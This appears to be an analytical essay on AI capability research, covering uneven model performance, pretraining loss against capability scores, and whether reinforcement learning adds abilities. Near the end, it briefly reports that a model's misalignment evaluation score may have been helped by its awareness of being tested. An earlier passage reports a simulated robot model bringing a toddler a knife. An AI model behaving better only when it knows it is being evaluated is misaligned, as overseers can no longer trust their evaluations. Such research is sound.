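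Models can also fall back on the familiar answer in research mathematics. The mathematician in Scientific American asked several models about idempotents (operations that have no further effect when repeated) in weak infinite-dimensional categories, an advanced setting. Every model wrongly assumed that idempotents behave there as they do in ordinary categories.

These failures are consistent with GPT-4 being able to do many tasks. McCoy and colleagues begin by observing that people can apply such models to almost anything, which led other researchers to write of "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in GPT-4. They argue that tests designed for people miss the weaknesses peculiar to language models. Their results show that a model can score well on one version of a task and worse on another that a person would find no harder.

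### Later tests of the same weakness

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to solve reasoning problems step by step. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* examined whether o1 still did worse when the answer was unlikely or the task was rare. The likelihood of the answer still mattered on all four tasks that tested it. But on five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 scored about the same on both tasks in each pair, whereas each earlier model had done much worse on at least some of the rare ones.

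The researchers suspected these tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order much better than into reverse order. A cipher that shifted letters by 12 places was harder than the common 13-place version only when the answer was a less likely sentence.

o1 also used far more tokens to work out acronyms formed from the second letter of each word instead of the first, though its accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.9%. The follow-up suggests letting models run code as a possible remedy. A short program that shifts letters works equally well whether or not the result makes sense.

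Tests from 2026 found related problems, though some used older models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) gave models a written strategy for a task, such as a reminder of what happens when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. This generally helped more on uncommon shifts than on common ones, and also helped weaker reasoning models. If a few sentences of advice can improve performance, models made at least some of the earlier errors because they failed to use an ability they had.

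*Rashid* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 enciphered text from several languages, along with examples and word meanings, and asked it to decipher the text and translate it into English. When the original was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently guessed that it was English. McCoy and colleagues would predict this, since English is so common online. But how common English is can't be the whole explanation, because the deciphered text was close to random even when GPT-5.1 guessed the language correctly.

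People's reasoning depends on content too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people's answers to everyday reasoning questions with the scores that 42 models gave to the possible answers. People were more accurate on questions where the models' scores were more favourable. Their accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher when a model's score was one standard deviation higher, even after the researchers accounted for how common the wording was. This means that sensitivity to content isn't enough to make a system narrow, unless people are narrow as well. It doesn't prove that people and models reason in the same way.

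### Easy questions, asked more than once

People rarely ask about ciphers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models' reliability on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

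The Google researchers grouped the questions into families of four close variants and tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and reached 100% when a success in any of four tries was enough. The researchers also calculated a stricter score that required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Smaller models did far worse, with one scoring 18.6%.

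Some of this drop follows from arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its errors are independent, its chance of getting four right in a row is

$$0.97^4 \approx 0.89$$

and its chance of getting 16 right in a row is about 61%. A person who occasionally slipped would also lose points under the stricter rule. The lower score therefore doesn't show by itself that a model has learned one variant of a task and not the others. Since the best models could solve everything within four tries, Kelly and colleagues' results point to inconsistent use of an ability more than to its absence.

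The scores also don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for weak spots. They started each family with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The results are still a warning for anyone who wants to automate a routine job, because a system that can do every step may fail too often to run unsupervised.

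Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text. This makes the exam weaker evidence against text prediction, which was unlikely to teach a model to see details such as which mugs are steaming. A model could be very good at answering any question asked in words and still lose points on this exam.

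### Narrow or uneven

Performance is uneven even within vision. *ARCH-B* (2026) asked people and 25 models to match floor plans with pictures of buildings and to solve related problems. On each kind of question, the best model beat the human average by between 40 and 68 percentage points. This comparison favors the models because it uses a different top model for each kind of question, and because people did only slightly better than guessing on some kinds.

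Yet Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reports that three leading models failed, on each of three attempts, to see that two more white books would fit into the gaps on a library shelf. Elorian chose this example to illustrate its benchmark, so it shows a kind of mistake models make but not how often they make it.

Given these failures, "uneven" describes the models better than "narrow" does, because no small family of tasks includes proving theorems, playing a toy piano with a robot's hand and reading architectural drawings. The models are uneven mainly by comparison with people, who find it easy to count mugs and very hard to multiply ten-digit numbers.

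A sceptic can reply that a large enough collection of narrow skills would look like general ability from outside. One way to tell them apart is to change the task. A collection of separate skills should fail until developers add the missing one, while a more general system should manage at least partly by adapting what it already has. In the RoboColiseum test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the instructions mentioned the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands, so it already had the skill and needed only a hint to apply it.

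In other tests, models' knowledge failed to carry over from one setting to another. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in text and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models almost always behaved safely. With the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, and they trace many of these failures to models misunderstanding their surroundings. A model may know that toddlers shouldn't have knives and still not recognise that it is bringing a knife to a toddler.

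Some weaknesses are shrinking quickly. Playground found no measurable progress from August 2025 to August 2026 on robot tasks that require precision. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds of success, relative to a fixed older system, rose 21-fold. This is evidence against treating the present gaps as permanent, but it doesn't show whether the newer models learned something general or had more practice at similar tasks.

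We can't attribute all the successes and failures in these tests to prediction. All the systems had been through post-training, which may explain some of the successes, and a model may misread a neon sign because of how its developers taught it to process images.

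## How much capability comes from prediction and how much from later training

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives prediction most of the credit for what current systems can do. Developers use many methods, but Pachocki thinks these are "mostly *harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of text. On this view, reinforcement learning directs abilities that pretraining has already produced. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later with figures from both companies, which include large gains in capability at almost constant pretraining loss. (They were debating how to pace AI development, for which Pachocki proposes limits based partly on loss and Kaplan favours a wider set of measures.)

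### OpenAI's loss figures

*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki links recent results in mathematics to an unnamed model with a loss of about 0.76. These losses use natural logarithms, so the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right token was about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the unnamed model.

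Most of the improvement since GPT-4 came in 2026. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They left out an unreleased OpenAI model, whose loss is lower still, at 0.732.

Nobody knows the lowest loss that any predictor could reach on this code, so it is hard to judge how large these improvements are. If the minimum is 0.60, GPT-4 was 0.31 above it, and the fall to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable loss. If the minimum is 0.30, the same fall removed only about a quarter.

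The loss of OpenAI's models fell slowly before 2026, which makes it hard to credit progress in that period to better prediction. The AI commentator thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and had only a slightly lower loss. On this reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

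Pachocki's claim could still be true. If GPT-4's base model already contained abilities that its developers hadn't learned to use, three years of later training could have brought them out. The loss figures track only when pretraining improved, so they don't identify where an ability came from.

### Earlier studies of loss and ability

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang, Shan and He, 2024) compared how well 31 public language models compressed text, which reflects their prediction loss, with their average scores on 12 benchmarks. The relationship was close to a straight line.

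Du et al. (2024) trained models of different sizes on different amounts of text. As long as the corpus, the tokens and the architecture stayed the same, models with equal loss did equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain threshold. (The earlier study *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* found that larger models could do better at equal loss, so the rule has exceptions.)

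*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examined how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on other texts and tasks. The training data determined that relationship, while the model's size and tokenizer mattered much less. Two models, even from the same company, could therefore reach the same loss on a test text but have different abilities because they were trained on different mixtures of data.

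If abilities appear at thresholds, it is also hard to predict from a falling loss which ones will come next. Pachocki extrapolates to losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what models could do at those losses. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that "Not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

### Equal loss and unequal scores

Kaplan compares loss with a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The original index comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model to compare models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 126 on it, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. Fable 5 scores 170 on Anthropic's internal version.

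The table shows Anthropic's scores next to each model's pretraining loss. The figures come from Kaplan's charts, as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Each company measures loss on its own data, so an OpenAI loss can't be compared with an Anthropic one.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
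| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

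The score rises by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, although their losses differ by only 0.002. The three Sonnets have the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores span more than 10 points. GPT-4.5 predicts OpenAI's code better than o3 does but scores 12 points lower. Among Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher than the August internal model despite its higher loss.

Small gaps in this table don't mean much. Epoch's range for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130, so the 3-point gap between the first two Sonnets could be noise. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is much less likely to be noise.

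*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Some of it also comes from the extra computation o1 and o3 use on each question, because both write out long reasoning before they answer. Pachocki acknowledges that pretraining loss doesn't reflect this benefit. The models learned to use the extra computation well through reinforcement learning, so it would be hard to say how many of the 22 points come from the training and how many from the computation.

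Kaplan concludes that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Loss tends to give a lower bound partly because, when two models have had roughly similar later training, the better predictor still tends to be more capable. For example, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5, whose loss is 0.028 lower, scores 10 points higher. Heavy reinforcement learning can lift a model well above the level its loss would suggest.

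OpenAI seems to have relied on post-training when it made GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that the company scaled up post-training on a smaller model because it was under pressure from competitors and didn't have time to do the same with a larger one.

Loss is still more informative than the amount of training computation, a common alternative. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan explains this by crediting better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. The effect of better algorithms appears in the loss but not in a count of operations.

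### Accelerations at different times

Capability and loss have also started improving faster at different times. In late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) broke down Epoch's index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running notes begun in 2024. The best available model's score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. This acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

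nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI both sped up because they began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Some people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to the help its engineers now get from coding agents, but nobody had explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

OpenAI's acceleration came while its pretraining loss was almost flat, so faster progress in prediction can't explain it. The same argument doesn't work for Anthropic, because its pretraining loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, over the same period that its scores improved.

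The timing of capability gains can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested for a speed-up on four measures, including the capability index, a combined mathematics score and the length of the tasks that models can complete, and found no speed-up on one of them. Where progress did speed up, the use of reinforcement learning, the amount of written reasoning and the computation spent on each answer all grew over the same period.

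According to 机器之心, OpenAI's prediction loss began falling faster in 2026, by a factor METR puts at roughly four to ten, but the capability index accelerated much less. The better predictions may still have been useful. Neither scale has a natural unit, so a fall of 0.1 in loss might correspond to 30 points on the index at one level of loss and 10 at another. A company also needs time to turn a new base model into a finished product.

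### What could distort the loss figures

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi worries that the published losses may not correct for this. Suppose GPT-4's tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the model's average loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of 0.96. Without a correction, the change would hide some of the progress in pretraining after GPT-4. It couldn't explain the fall since February 2026 unless the tokenizer had changed again.

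The held-out sample is also small, as OpenAI admits. This matters less for comparisons between OpenAI's own models, because they are all tested on the same text and an unusually difficult file raises every model's loss. But a small sample of one company's code could still be a poor guide to how well the models predict anything else.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of testing on code. Developers have emphasized code more in recent training, so newer models may have become much better at predicting code without improving as much on other text. Raschka gives this some support by mentioning the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may produce pretraining gains. thezvi thinks an artefact is possible but doubts that it explains the curve.

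Differences in training method can change the loss without changing the finished product much. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them, include how developers shrink the weight updates near the end of training and whether they add other objectives alongside next-token prediction. A formatting mismatch between the test text and the training text can also raise the loss. Ivanov gives an extreme case in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing one, because it gives the right token a probability of zero, yet it could be arbitrarily capable in other ways.

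### A regression on open models

Ivanov avoided several of these problems by measuring models whose weights anyone can download. The data cover 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion weights. For each one, Ivanov calculated the loss of the base model on text written after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted it so that different tokenizers didn't affect the result. The next step was to fit the formula

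$$\text{score} \approx a + b \times (\text{base-model loss}) + c \times (\text{release date})$$

where the score is the finished model's result on Epoch's index. Loss and date together account for 90% of the variation in the scores.

The fitted value of $c$ is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If two of these models have equally good base models and one came out a year later, the formula gives the newer one a score 6.9 points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era. Ivanov divides the first rate by the second and estimates that scores at fixed loss rise 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

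The same data can be used to answer Ord. Ivanov measured loss on three text mixtures of web pages, code and miscellaneous material. Models that did well on one mixture generally did well on the others, and the 52% figure hardly changed whichever one Ivanov used.

This supports the regression but only partly answers the objection to OpenAI's curve. A trillion-weight model predicts nearly every kind of text better than an 8-billion-weight model, so we would expect a strong correlation across such a wide range of sizes. A recent shift towards code could depart only slightly from that pattern and still account for much of one company's change over nine months. OpenAI could test this by scoring the same models on a fixed sample of ordinary prose.

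It is tempting to read 52% as the share of capability that comes from later training, leaving 48% for prediction. The regression doesn't support that reading, for several reasons:

- The release date stands in for everything that changed over time apart from loss. This includes reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before each answer, and pretraining text that happens to suit the benchmarks better without lowering the loss.
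- Companies that can afford better pretraining can probably afford better post-training too. The formula would then credit some of the benefit of post-training to the lower loss.
- All 19 models had already been through training for reasoning. The 6.9 points measure how much the methods outside pretraining improved each year, and give no indication of how far the scores would fall if developers left out post-training altogether.
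- The 90% describes how well loss and date explain the scores jointly. It doesn't divide the credit between them.

Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. When the analysis used only one company's models, the estimate could move more, although its error bars still included 52%.

### Why the credit doesn't divide neatly

OpenAI's figures show that we can't divide the credit between prediction and later training by simple addition. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.143 fall in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would account for about 51 points, slightly more than the actual rise of 49.4. But the step from GPT-4o to o3 added 22 points with almost no change in loss, and Astra presumably benefits from the methods used for o3 as well. Adding the two contributions gives 73 points, far more than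 the actual rise.

The trouble is partly that a rate estimated from two models is very rough. Later training and better prediction may also supply some of the same abilities, so a model with one gains less from the other. They can also reinforce each other. Suppose reinforcement learning adds 5 points to a weak base model's score and 25 to a strong one's. The strong model's 25-point gain depends on both stages, and there is no correct way to split it between them.

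Kaplan has some preliminary evidence that stronger base models benefit more from later training, though it concerns conduct rather than ability. Anthropic post-trained four Claude models at about the same time and then tested them for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest base model, scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may have improved its score.

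Pretraining also increases what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found models complete more tasks this way as their loss falls. Results on these tasks are better evidence for Pachocki's view than the overall index, because the model can't make up for a weak network by reasoning at length. Post-training may still have contributed, since it changes the same weights.

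The two stages are also becoming harder to tell apart. Kaplan lists synthetic data, meaning text generated for training, among the things developers now spend computing power on. If a model finds a new method through reinforcement learning and its developers put the resulting solutions into the next corpus, the next base model learns the method by predicting text. Its loss on similar problems falls, even though the method was first found through reinforcement learning. Developers can also add next-token prediction to the reinforcement-learning stage, and Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining would encourage them to do so.

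### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea that later training only brings out what a base model can already do. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gives models many attempts at each problem and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. This measure is called pass@k, where $k$ is the number of attempts. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a particular problem on each independent attempt, then for that problem

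$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

In a hypothetical test of ten problems, a base model has a 10% chance of solving each one. After reinforcement learning, the model has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. With one attempt at each problem, the base model solves 10% on average and the trained model 54%. With 100 attempts at each, the base model solves practically all of them and the trained model 60%.

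Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to most of the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning they studied made models more reliable at finding solutions the base models could already produce, but somewhat narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did widen that range.

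Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. If the answer to a competition problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that picks numbers at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked some of the base models' reasoning by hand and found valid solutions to most of the hard problems they examined. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, because the code has to pass tests.

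Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the effect of guessing in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and another language model judged its reasoning to be correct too. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent competition problems, even with a large number of attempts. This result depends on the judge, which could favour the tidier style of a trained model.

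Another reply is that Yue and colleagues looked at models that hadn't had enough reinforcement learning. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed on every attempt. But the starting model had already been trained on reasoning written by a much larger model, so the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities, but not that it can do so for a model that has only been pretrained.

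*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), reports a more controlled experiment. The researchers invented simple operations on strings of letters and taught a model each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations. The model learned to combine them, and could also handle longer chains than any it had practised. Training it to predict the tokens of correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. Here reinforcement learning added the skill of combining operations, but the model had to know the separate operations already.

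These experiments used small models, and the leading companies now do far more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of different training environments, according to 机器之心. We therefore can't infer from the 2025 results how much new ability reinforcement learning adds to a model such as Claude Fable 5.2.

They also leave open what it means for a base model to have an ability. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost every string, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce a correct answer to anything, as would random typing. An ability is useful only if the model can succeed within a practical number of attempts.

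Reliability matters most in long tasks. Suppose a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A base model that gets each step right 60% of the time would finish about once in 120 billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises that rate to 98%, the model would finish about 36% of the time. For anyone who wants the job done, this is a new capability, though one could also say that training only brought out an existing skill, because the base model could already do each step.

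Reinforcement learning can make successful attempts more likely only if some attempts succeed. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have about one chance in $10^{94}$ of writing a particular 20-token answer, so it would practically never earn a reward to learn from. By contrast, a Go program can start from random moves and improve by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did in 2017, because one side wins even when both play badly.
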